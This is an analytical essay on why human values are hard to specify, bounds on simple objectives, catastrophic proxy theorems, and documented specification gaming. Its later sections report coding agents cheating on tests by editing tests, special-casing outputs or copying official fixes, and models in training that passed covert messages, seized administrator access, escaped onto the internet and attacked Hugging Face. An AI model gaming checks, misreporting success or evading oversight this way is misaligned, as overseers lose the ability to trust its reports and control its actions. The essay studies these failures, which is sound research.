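In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky holds that human values take a long description, so an AI that had to act acceptably without ever looking at humans again would need a large amount of data in its objective. He also holds that human values are fragile, because losing just one part of that data could leave the future worthless.

The 2009 essay illustrates the fragility of value with minds that have every human value but one. A mind without boredom finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. A mind that values the feeling of discovery, but not actual discoveries, pursues only the feeling. A mind that values everything except conscious experience makes real discoveries but nobody is there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

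In the example of boredom, an agent that wants only a high total score will soon stop exploring and repeat the best experience it has found, because further tries can hardly improve on it. If each new experience has a random score between 0 and 1, the best score so far averages 0.9 after 9 tries and 0.99 after 99. People want some novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky regards as a peculiarity of human evolution that other minds need not share.

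He claims that more than one of the possible omissions would be fatal by itself, but not that all of them would. He would welcome a civilization of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't understand, but he thinks one will arise only if whatever shapes the future values such things.

All three examples remove a value completely, and smaller errors may do much less damage. When three attributes shared 300 units, giving one of them half its proper weight lowered the true value only from 30 to 28.9. So whether value is fragile depends on the kind of error, and the examples alone don't show how common the fatal kinds are.

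### A limit on what a short objective can produce

The link between short objectives and simple optima has an elementary proof. Suppose an agent can reach a finite set of states, R, and exactly one of them, x*, scores highest on the objective U. A program can print x* by listing the reachable states, computing the objective for each, and keeping the best. The program needs a description of R, a description of U, and some code for the search. If K stands for description length, then

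K(x*) ≤ K(U) + K(R) + c,

where c is the length of the search code and is the same for every objective. The search might take longer than the age of the universe, but description length ignores running time. The choice of programming language matters little. As Aaronson and colleagues explain, switching languages changes every description length by at most a constant, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for the other.

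The proof applies only to objectives that a program can compute. "Make the world's description length as large as possible" is a short sentence, but its optimum has the longest description of any reachable state. This doesn't contradict the bound, because no program can compute description length in general.

An objective of 1,000 bits is about 125 characters of plain text, or one long sentence. If describing the reachable set takes another 1,000 bits, as it might for every arrangement of a given number of particles in a box, then the optimum can be described in at most 2,000 bits plus a constant. A human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly six billion bits without compression. It contains many repeats and would compress somewhat, but nobody expects it to shrink to a few thousand bits.

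A simple whole can have complicated parts, but the observable universe is too small for a simple optimum to contain a person's genome. A catalog of every possible DNA sequence, for example, is easy to describe and includes everyone's genome, but specifying where a particular genome is in the catalog takes about as many bits as writing it out. The observable universe has no room for such a catalog. It holds about 10⁷⁹ protons' worth of matter, by the figures used earlier, so specifying any one proton takes fewer than 300 bits. If a person's genome were anywhere in the optimum, "the DNA at this position" would describe it in about 2,300 bits plus a constant, which is far fewer than a genome requires.

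### When many states tie

Most physical objectives have more than one optimal microstate. With 1,000 coins and the objective "as even a split as possible", about 2⁹⁹⁵ arrangements tie for best. The same search program can print all of them, so the full set also has a short description. Specifying one arrangement within the set then takes up to 995 more bits.

Describing a typical optimum takes nearly all of those bits. There are fewer than 2⁹⁷⁵ programs shorter than 975 bits, so fewer than one optimum in a million has a description that short. The details of a typical optimum are therefore random.

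Sophistication measures only the information in an object's regularities. Aaronson and colleagues describe a variant that looks for the shortest description of a set in which the object is a typical member, and they cite a theorem that this variant is practically equivalent to the standard definition. A typical winner is a typical member of the set of winners, so its sophistication is at most about K(U) + K(R).

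Low sophistication reveals less about an object than it seems to, however, because random processes with short descriptions almost always produce objects with low sophistication. If the laws of physics and the early universe both have short descriptions, forests and people probably have low sophistication too. Sophistication defined without a limit on computing time may therefore fail to distinguish a forest from a gas.

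Some of the tied states may also be far from typical. For example, a row of 1,000 coins with an even split of heads and tails could spell out a short message. Whether the agent preserves such a message depends on how it chooses among the tied states. An agent that chose the one requiring the fewest flips might leave most of an existing message in place, while an agent that chose the first in alphabetical order would erase it.

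### What the bound leaves open

A short objective can still have a rich optimum if the reachable set R reflects the structure of the present world. What an agent on Earth can reach depends on what is already here, so describing R may require describing Earth, including every genome on it. For example, an agent that starts from the present world satisfies the short objective "move as few particles as possible" by leaving everything alone.

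This escape works less well for an objective whose best state depends on only a few facts about the starting state. For example, the largest possible black hole depends mainly on how much mass the agent can collect, and hardly at all on the forests and cities that supplied it.

Short programs can also produce intricate results. Aaronson and colleagues mention Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbors are alive. The rules take a few lines, but one starting pattern of five live cells takes 1,103 steps to settle down and sends out small moving patterns along the way. The rules of Go fit on a page. A perfect strategy would look far more intricate, but a short program could in principle find it by searching every possible game.

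A short objective might therefore have an optimum as intricate as an organism, such as a machine that repairs and copies itself. The bound excludes only details that no short program can generate. A real forest has many such details, because it depends on billions of years of chance mutations, storms and collisions. If the reachable set is simple, a short objective could produce some forest, but not specifically the one that exists.

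A long objective does not guarantee a rich outcome. If one clause in a thousand-page list of human values gave overwhelming weight to the quantity of gold, the list's optimum would be about as dull as that of "maximize gold".

The bound also qualifies Tegmark's argument that there is no reason to expect any definable goal to guarantee human survival. His list of definable goals includes particle arrangements. "Keep every particle where it is now" is as definable as any other goal on the list, and its optimum includes everyone now alive.

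An objective that cannot simply point to the present world has to spell out the arrangement of matter, which makes it very long. Liquid water at room temperature has an entropy equivalent to about 12 bits per molecule, so specifying the exact arrangement of a 70-kilogram person, treated as water, would take about 3 × 10²⁸ bits.

Keeping every particle in a fixed arrangement would be a terrible goal, since people whose particles never move are not alive. Tegmark notes that an arrangement reached before the end of time will typically not last. A better objective would allow a wide range of histories in which people go on living, and would need a rule for deciding which histories qualify. Goals that include human survival can thus be defined, but the examples are either very long or refer to something outside the objective.

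### Choosing a reward before the agent has explored

The elementary bound applies to one objective and one reachable set, but a designer usually chooses an objective without knowing exactly what the agent will be able to do. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculated how much information about the designer's preferences a safe objective must contain in that situation.

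In the model, the designer's true reward, r*, assigns each outcome a number between −1 and 1. The agent optimizes a proxy, r̂, which depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. The environment determines the chance of each outcome under each policy. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns the environment. The agent then learns the environment completely and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

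The theorem concerns the *mutual information* I(r*; r̂), which is the number of bits by which knowing the proxy reduces uncertainty about the true reward. A fixed-length message conveying the designer's preferences must have at least this many bits. If the length can vary, the average can be slightly shorter, by at most about 25 bits when the mutual information is nine million bits.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines:

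- An *uninformed policy* reflects no knowledge of the environment or of the designer's preferences. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which will probably fall over and lie there. The best expected reward from such a policy is the *contemporary value*, V₀, since it leaves the world roughly as it is.
- An *uninformed reward* is a goal that reflects no such knowledge, but the agent pursues it with full knowledge of the environment. A superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. The best expected true reward from such a goal is the *primordial value*, V̄.

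They expect V̄ to be close to zero and V₀ to be well above it. This can happen if most policies lead to a small group of tolerable outcomes, while a random goal is likely to lead to one of the many others. They count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, V†, which lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀. Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward that results from the best uninformed reward.

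A physical objective may fall under the second baseline. If a designer picks "total entropy" because it is exact, and would have picked it whatever people valued, it contains no information about human preferences. Its expected true reward is then at most V̄, by definition. The main question is then whether V̄ is as low as Marklund and colleagues suppose, which they support with the robot example but do not prove.

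### The inequality and its proof

The theorem covers everything between those purely physical goals and a perfect objective. The *attainability* of an outcome is the chance that a capable agent trying to produce it would succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might face. Let p be the highest attainability of any outcome, and let q stand for V̄ + σ̄/2. If the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

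I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × [V† log₂(V†/q) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − q))].

The expression in square brackets is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it gives a minimum number of bits needed to raise a success rate from q to V†.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, q is 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million), and p is one in a million. The first term in the brackets is 0.5 × 19, or 9.5, and the second is almost exactly −0.5. The total is 9 bits, and dividing by p gives nine million bits, about the size of the *E. coli* genome. The table gives the requirement for other values of p and q.

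| Highest attainability | Bits needed if q = 2⁻²⁰ | Bits needed if q = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 9 | 49 |
| One in ten | 90 | 490 |
| One in a million | 9 million | 49 million |
| One in a trillion | 9 trillion | 49 trillion |

Making safe outcomes enormously rarer multiplies the requirement by about five. Making each outcome harder to attain can multiply it by a million.

Marklund and colleagues explain the reason with a simplified case in which every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose all outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups. Only one group will be attainable, and the designer has to finish the proxy before learning which. The agent will then choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward.

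The proxy must therefore have a good winner in each of many groups. If a blind choice is safe with probability 2⁻²⁰, making one group's winner safe half the time takes at least 9 bits. Rewards in different groups are independent, so information about one group is useless for the others, and a million groups need at least nine million bits. Concentrating on some of the groups doesn't reduce the total. Making the winner certain to be safe in half of them and ignoring the rest would take 20 bits for each of 500,000 groups, or ten million in all.

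The proof also suggests waiting as a remedy, since the minimum would fall from nine million bits to nine if the designer could wait until the attainable group was known. This fits Yudkowsky's version of the claim, which assumes that the AI gets no further data from humans. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on agents that keep learning what people want by asking about uncertain outcomes or receiving feedback as they act. They also prove that a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent optimizes it only weakly.

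### How much depends on independence

The theorem assumes that each outcome's reward is independent of every other's. A designer who learned that people would hate a blackout on Tuesday would then know nothing more about whether they would hate one on Wednesday. Because the designer could never state a general rule, a safe proxy would need an enormous list of individual outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version that allows some generalization. They divide the outcomes into cells, and all outcomes in a cell have the same reward. The designer and agent both know which outcomes belong together, and rewards in different cells are independent. The inequality stays the same, except that p becomes the highest attainability of any cell, where a cell's attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring about some outcome in it.

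They argue that the requirement may remain just as large, because if similar outcomes are always attainable or unattainable together, a cell is no easier to attain than a single outcome. But it is just as easy to construct a case where the requirement is smaller. If a cell contains a billion outcomes and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, at least one almost certainly will be, and the theorem then requires only nine bits.

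Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its proxy objective rewards it for having few outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when sensor readings cross a limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces the number of shutdowns, and changes the simulator so that the software still passes. The grid is now at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. Engineers can forbid any trick they have noticed, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

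They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. An outcome here is a complete history of the prompts, data and logs the agent will see. The estimate seems too high for what the theorem measures, because the expression in brackets counts only the bits needed to find some safe outcome. If one history in a million were safe, finding one would take about 20 bits, however long the histories were.

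A capable agent could also almost always bring about some history in which the grid keeps running as it does today. If people valued all such histories about equally, those histories would form one cell that was nearly certain to be attainable, and the theorem would set almost no minimum on the information the objective must contain. The designer would still have to explain to the agent what "as it does today" includes. That may be hard, but the theorem doesn't show that it takes millions of bits.

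Another assumption is that the designer's preferences contain no information about what is attainable. This is doubtful for human beings, because evolution shaped their preferences in the world where the agent will act. People want food, company and shelter partly because their ancestors could get them. Marklund and colleagues have found a real reason why an objective fixed in advance can require a lot of information, but the amount depends on how well preferences generalize, which their model leaves out or treats only in an extreme form.

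### Whether trained models already hold the information

Even nine million bits is very little compared with the information in a language model's training data. At 0.71 bits per character, the best rate in the compression experiments described earlier, ten trillion characters of training text would contain about seven trillion bits. Most of those bits have nothing to do with what people value, but nine million is only about one part in 800,000 of the total.

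Biology also suggests a limit on how complicated human values can be. Whatever evolution contributed to them has to pass through the genome, which holds at most about six billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. Upbringing and culture add more, but people have written a great deal of that down.

Preference data alone would supply this much information slowly. In a common training method, people choose the better of two responses, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. Each choice conveys at most one bit, so nine million bits would require at least nine million choices, assuming the selection of pairs adds no information. But a reward model built on a language model can also draw on what the language model learned from text. Marklund and colleagues are right that their inequality applies to learned objectives, but a learned objective might well satisfy it.

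The inequality gives the least information a safe proxy can have, but satisfying it doesn't guarantee safety, because a proxy with far more information might still go wrong in one important place. A model may also recognize a bad outcome, as GPT-4o did with the tumor plan, without having human values as its objective.

Training can also instill the wrong objective, as it did in the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, point out that a finite set of examples is compatible with many more wrong functions than right ones. A reward model could therefore assign a high reward to a bad outcome unlike any in its training data, and an agent searching for the highest reward would tend to choose that outcome.

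### Objectives that are almost right

Cross and colleagues examine how close to the truth an objective has to be to exclude such mistakes. They start with a general definition of an optimizer as a rule that takes an objective g, an initial probability for every state, and an amount of optimizing power k, and returns new probabilities. When k is zero, the probabilities don't change. As k increases, the expected value of g never falls. As k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states where g is arbitrarily close to its maximum, and the expected value of g approaches that maximum.

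One example is the *Boltzmann optimizer*, which multiplies the initial probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Another optimizer goes directly to a best state as soon as k is above zero. Cross and colleagues call a proxy *catastrophic* if the expected true value approaches the lowest possible value for every optimizer and every initial distribution that gives every state a nonzero probability. They also define *partial catastrophe*, in which true value ends up at or below some chosen level η.

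In their railway example, two trains approach a junction with two switches. People would most like both to go straight. If one train turns, the outcome is slower, and if both turn, they crash. The proxy matches human values on three of the four states but gives the crash the highest score.

| State | Human value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
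| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

Applying the Boltzmann optimizer to this proxy, with all four states equally likely at the start, gives the following results.

| Optimizing power k | Chance of a crash | Expected proxy value | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

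Weak optimization hardly matters here, because the proxy is right about most states. Strong optimization makes the single error decisive.

The same construction works in any finite world with values from 0 to 1, as long as people value some states more than others and give no state a perfect 1. The proxy copies the true objective but raises the worst state's score to 1. This makes it catastrophic, although it is wrong about only one state. Cross and colleagues conclude that a limit on the share of states scored wrongly excludes every catastrophic proxy only if it allows no mistakes. A junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 possible settings, so a proxy that scored 99.9999% of them correctly could still give the highest score to a crash.

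A catastrophic proxy must contain more errors if people regard some states as perfect, because it has to lower the scores of all those states as well as raise the score of a worst one. If 99 of 1,000 states are perfect and people assign at least three different values overall, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about at least 100 states. A guarantee that the proxy is wrong about fewer than 10% of states would therefore rule out total catastrophe, though the optimizer might still reach a mediocre state.

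### Continuous worlds and complete lists of attributes

In the continuous version, a state is a point with n coordinates, which might give the positions of atoms in a closed space. The true objective and the proxy are both continuous and range from 0 to 1. Training guarantees that the proxy is within α of the true objective except in a small share β of sampled cases. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy always exists, however small α and β are.

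The proof adds a narrow spike to the true objective. Suppose the world is a line from 0 to 1 and people value each point at its distance from 0. To stay within a tolerance of 0.01, the proxy limits values to the range from 0.005 to 0.995, except that it rises to 1 in a narrow spike at the worst point and falls to 0 in a narrow dip elsewhere to keep the full range. If the spike and dip together cover less than a thousandth of the line, a test at a random point will miss them more than 99.9% of the time, but a strong enough optimizer will end up at the top of the spike.

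If there were only one worst state, testing it would defeat this construction. The theorem assumes that testers draw states from a spread-out distribution, in which each individual state has probability zero. But even if they always tested the worst state, a proxy could have its spike just beside it, and the result would be almost as bad.

The last version describes each state by a list of attributes, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does, but requires the proxy to rise with every attribute people value. The optimum then lies on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. Cross and colleagues prove that optimizing some proxy of this kind brings true value down to η or below if and only if some point on the frontier has a true value of η or less.

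One example is a restaurant agent whose goals are both to serve more meals and to satisfy customers. With a fixed budget, buying cheaper ingredients lets it serve more meals but makes customers less satisfied. A state with the lowest possible satisfaction can still be on the frontier if it allows the agent to serve the most meals. An agent maximizing a proxy that rises with both attributes might therefore choose that state.

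Including every attribute in the objective helps a good deal, even if the weights are wrong. In the example with 300 units, the worst point on the frontier gives all the units to one attribute and has a value of 17.3. Optimizing any proxy that rises with all three attributes therefore yields at least 17.3. An objective that counts none of the attributes could leave all three at zero.

### Whether training would find a catastrophic proxy

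These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues add that the spiked proxy isn't a natural one, and that they would expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if a training method gave strong guarantees.

*Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* warns against confusing the claim that every misspecified goal becomes dangerous at some level of optimization with the claim that a single level is dangerous for all of them. The theorems about nearly correct proxies establish less than either claim, because they show only that at least one dangerous proxy is close to the true objective.

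Estimating the risk would require a probability for each proxy that training might produce. Cross and colleagues consider assigning higher probabilities to simpler functions, since there is evidence that machine learning favors them. But simplicity is measured relative to a programming language, and a suitable choice of language can make the probability of any particular function as large or as small as one likes. A catastrophic proxy also might not be very complicated, since "the true objective, with the worst state moved to the top" is only a little longer than the true objective.

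The harm done by a proxy's errors depends heavily on their kind. Suppose a world has a million states, none with a true value above 0.9. The proxy is correct except at 1,000 states chosen at random, where its score is a random number between 0 and 1. About 100 of those scores will be above 0.9, so a strong optimizer will almost certainly choose a state with a wrong score. On average, that state's true value is no better than that of a state picked at random. If most states are nearly worthless, the outcome probably will be too, even though the proxy is correct for 99.9% of states.

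Now suppose a second proxy is slightly wrong about every state, but never by more than 0.05. The state it ranks highest can then be at most 0.1 worse than the true best. This proxy is far safer to optimize than the first, even though it is wrong a thousand times as often.

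## What optimizers have done with simple objectives

We have to look at real systems to learn how often people choose dangerous proxies and what happens when they do, because the proofs show only that such proxies exist. *Specification gaming* is when a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. Researchers have described cases of it since at least the 1990s. Some systems increased the intended quantity to a useless extreme, and others exploited an error in a simulator or a measurement. A few damaged something that people valued, and only these are direct evidence that optimizing a simple objective is destructive.

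### Speed, height and energy

Many early cases had physical quantities as objectives. They come from digital evolution, in which a program makes many randomly altered copies of a design, scores each with a formula called a fitness function, and breeds the next generation from the highest scorers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers in the field.

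In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures, made of connected blocks, that could walk. A creature's fitness was its average speed over the ground during a simulated life of ten seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but the creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to get further. A toppling pole moves its center sideways by about half its height, so over ten seconds a 2-meter pole averages 0.1 meters per second and a 20-meter pole averages 1. The score rises in proportion to height, so a creature could improve it by growing taller, without evolving legs.

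Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump. At first, he scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimeters tall that jumped about 7 centimeters, but a few produced motionless towers. Krcah then rewarded the distance between the ground and whichever block had started lowest. Some creatures evolved into a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top. They kicked off and fell head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air. They scored nearly ten times better than before without jumping.

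In a similar case, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red toy brick on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of one face of the red brick. It learned to turn the red brick instead. Thorstad retells the case from a list that Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020.

In these cases the score was accurate, since the towers really were tall. The winning designs were also much simpler than the ones the researchers wanted, which fits the claim that physical quantities tend to have simple extremes. But the simulations contained nothing of value for the creatures to use up, so the cases provide no evidence on whether reaching an extreme uses up what people care about.

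Sims then gave each creature time to fall over before the program began measuring its speed. After this and other repairs, the creatures evolved many interesting ways of moving, even though the objective was still little more than "go fast". A simple physical objective can still produce fairly elaborate bodies when the constraints rule out the easy extremes, much as Lotka's principle relies on the constraints that organisms face in nature.

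Researchers cannot always find all the constraints. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, something like the hollow cage known as a buckyball. The fitness function came from the physicists' own well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms. The search put every atom at the same point in space. After the physicists corrected the model, the search found very low energies by breaking a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

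### Energy from faulty physics

Punch's carbon was an extreme that existed only because the model was wrong. Other optimizers exploited errors that created energy from nothing. When Sims evolved swimmers, his simulator calculated their motion by Euler's method, which holds velocities and forces constant during each short time step. The resulting errors grow with the speed of the movement. For a weight bouncing on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωΔt)², where ω is the rate of oscillation and Δt is the length of the step. If ωΔt is 0.1, the weight gains 1% per step and has 2.7 times its original energy after 100 steps. A weight that bounces twice as fast gains four times as much in each step. Sims's creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly and swam at impossible speeds.

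Nick Cheney and colleagues had a related problem with soft robots. Their simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots shrank to a handful of cells and sank slightly into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed them back out, and the repeated pushes moved them along the ground.

In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and programs scored better for applying gentler forces. Evolution almost immediately found programs with nearly perfect scores. They applied a force so large that its value overflowed the computer's memory and registered as zero.

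None of this would work outside a simulator, because real physics has no rounding errors to exploit. But a real agent still has to measure its objective and can interfere with the measurement. Thorstad mentions an agent that had to minimize the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball but instead hovered in front of it, which looked like a successful grasp to the human judge.

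Cheating a measurement is different from degrading the world. An agent that can set its energy meter to any value has less reason to build collectors around the Sun, unless it wants the energy to protect the meter. The bucket and claw examples are good evidence that measurements become unreliable when an agent optimizes for them, but they do little to show that pursuing a physical quantity would strip the Earth.

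### Deleted files and felled trees

Programs that repair other programs have come somewhat closer to doing real damage. GenProg evolves changes to faulty software, and its fitness function counts how many tests the altered software passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. In another project, the fitness function limited processor use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

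Another experiment compared each candidate program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs got perfect scores at once, although they were still plainly broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and without them the scoring program gave every candidate full marks.

In a 1997 student tournament at the University of Texas, a program won games of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board by exhausting its opponents' memory. It had evolved to make a move extremely far away, and its opponents crashed and forfeited when they tried to expand their representation of the board to include that move.

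The objectives did not include the answer files or the opponents' memory, and losing them raised the score in both cases. The resource theorems predict this pattern, though here it appeared on a trivial scale. The researchers eventually got GenProg to produce working repairs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behavior.

Thorstad describes a simulated case with a more obvious environmental parallel. An agent trained where trees were plentiful learned to chop them down as fast as possible. In new places, this led to deforestation. An agent maximizing its wood over a long period would presumably have left enough trees standing to regrow. This agent was applying a habit from training where it no longer made sense, so the case shows a failure of learning more than what the optimum looks like.

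Collections like these cannot show how common such outcomes are. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and chose what they call a "greatest hits" selection. Nobody counted the runs in which the fitness function worked as intended, and estimating a rate would take an experiment that records those runs too. Marklund and colleagues, who argue that fixed objectives become catastrophic for highly capable agents, accept that most known examples are benign and that designers can typically fix the objective.

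### How often coding agents cheat

The best measurements concern language models that write software, because programmers already judge software by automatic tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) detects cheating by taking existing coding tasks, each with a written specification and a set of tests, and altering the tests to contradict the specification. One version makes a single expected answer wrong, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. A program that follows the specification will fail, so any model that passes must have cheated.

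The agents had instructions to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were flawed. Each agent could submit up to ten times and saw which tests it had failed. On SWE-bench, which uses real faults in large software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in which one test expected a wrong answer. On LiveCodeBench, which has smaller, self-contained tasks, it passed 2.9% of such tasks. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%.

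Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks. Some of their programs recognized a particular test and returned the output it required, some counted how often a test had called them and changed their answer accordingly, and some redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

Small changes in the setup made a large difference, as the following results show. All are for contradictory tests.

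| Change to the setup | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict wording instead of loose, LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict wording instead of loose, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict wording instead of loose, SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human, SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

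The loosest instructions on LiveCodeBench required the agent to follow the specification and pass every test. It could not do both, so the cheating rates under this wording need careful interpretation. But GPT-5 and o3 also cheated more than 85% of the time when the instructions covered only the specification and forbade changes to the tests. Letting agents ask for help reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1 than for the OpenAI models. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero for all of them but worsened results on the original, solvable tasks.

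*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 successful runs on five sets of tasks that agents could solve honestly, since impossible tasks might provoke behavior that ordinary ones would not. Language models judged each run, and a run counted as a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had deliberately used an illegitimate method that affected its score, or was meant to. Two of the researchers also labeled 39 runs by hand. They agreed on 31, and the language models' verdicts matched theirs on all 31.

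The table shows their results for SWE-Bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench. A task counts as a violation if any of the model's successful attempts was a violation, so the violation rate for single attempts could be lower.

| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
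| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

In most of the violations, the agent looked up the answer. The tasks come from public software projects whose stored history often still contained the official fix. Copying that fix defeats the purpose of the benchmark but leaves the software working. Violations were rarer on Terminal-Bench 2.1, another of the five sets, at about 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3% for Fable 5.1.

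Fable 5 had violations in 24 of the 36 tasks that it and Fable 5.1 both passed, so the sharp fall in violations among the newest models is not just a result of their passing fewer of the tasks that invite cheating. Luo and colleagues still do not attribute the fall to better alignment, because they did not ensure that every model had the same access to the project history and the internet.

There is also no clear rule that more capable models cheat more. In Rogero's summary, the coding company Cursor found that they generally do, except among GPT models, and Zhong and colleagues found the same, except among Claude models. On SpecBench, a benchmark of longer coding projects, more capable models cheated less. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured cheating rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Opportunity seems to matter at least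 as much as capability. Luo and colleagues cite measurements by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, showing that o3 cheated in 30.4% of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another. One possible reason is that agents could see the scoring code in the first set.

### Keeping a quantity at a set level

Passing more coding tests is always better, but living things mostly need quantities to stay within a range. A body, for example, can be too hot or too cold. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models could keep quantities within such ranges. They gave two small models four text-based tasks, with ten trials of 100 steps each. At every step, the model read a few numbers describing its situation, chose how much to consume and read its reward. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports the results.

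| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Harvest a resource that regrows | One model took too little and the other too much, but neither exhausted it |
| Hold one quantity near a target | Both models largely succeeded |
| Hold two independent quantities near their targets | Both models often pushed one far past its target, and sometimes neglected one |
| Collect two goods, each with diminishing returns | Both models often collected only one of them, though less often after a hint to balance |

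Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that language models under sustained use drift toward maximizing a single quantity without limit, even when their instructions describe several goals with limits. The failures typically came after a stretch of competent behavior, and the models rarely recovered. One model began to consume more with each step.

The behavior looks like that of a runaway optimizer, but it lowered the score. The rewards fell when a quantity overshot its target, and they were higher when the two goods were balanced. For example, if the reward for each good were the square root of the amount collected and the model could take ten units per step, taking five of each would give a reward of 4.5, while taking ten of one would give 3.2. A system that maximized its stated objective would therefore have behaved well on these tasks. The results suggest that writing sensible limits into an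 objective is not enough if the system doesn't pursue that objective reliably, but they are not evidence about what the optimum of a simple objective looks like.

A more mundane explanation also fits. Pihlakas and colleagues suggest that a model may start to imitate its own recent actions, so that a few increases in a row lead to more. They also cite Vending-Bench, in which language models ran a simulated vending machine business for long periods. Some runs collapsed because a model forgot its orders or misread a delivery schedule, errors unrelated to maximizing.

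It is hard to tell how common the runaway behavior was, because Pihlakas and colleagues published annotated logs only for trials that failed. They argue that averages would hide the pattern, since the models start to fail at different steps and favor different goods from trial to trial. That is a good reason to read individual runs, but a count of the failed runs would still have been useful. They also did most of the work at a hackathon in early 2025, and both models they tested are far weaker than current ones.

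### Damage outside the test

Some cheating has caused harm. The most serious case in Rogero's review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligent AI, involved models that OpenAI was training in 2026. For more than two months, the models exploited an internal system for managing software, first passing messages to one another through it and later gaining administrator control. OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed in early July. It removed the models' access, patched the weaknesses and continued the training. Within days, the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. They then broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, and several other victims.

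The models were apparently trying to cheat on their assigned tests. This makes cheating a measure harder to separate from damaging the world than it looked with the tomato bucket. An agent can take answers from an unlocked drawer without doing harm, but if they are on someone else's computer, it has to break in. Rogero reports that agents often escalate this way. An agent that cannot find leaked answers on the web may look for the test's source code, and when developers block that, it may look for other copies.

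The attack is also the closest real parallel to the theorems of Benson-Tilsen and Soares. The security of Hugging Face's computers was presumably not part of the models' objective, and access to those computers could raise the score. But the models' objective seems to have been limited, like that of the agent that took one bucket of sand from the beach. An agent that has reached a test's maximum score gains nothing from another break-in, whereas captured energy can keep increasing up to the physical limits.

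Problems in ordinary use have been milder. Rogero cites a 2026 study in which the research group Transluce searched transcripts of real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Just under 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case.

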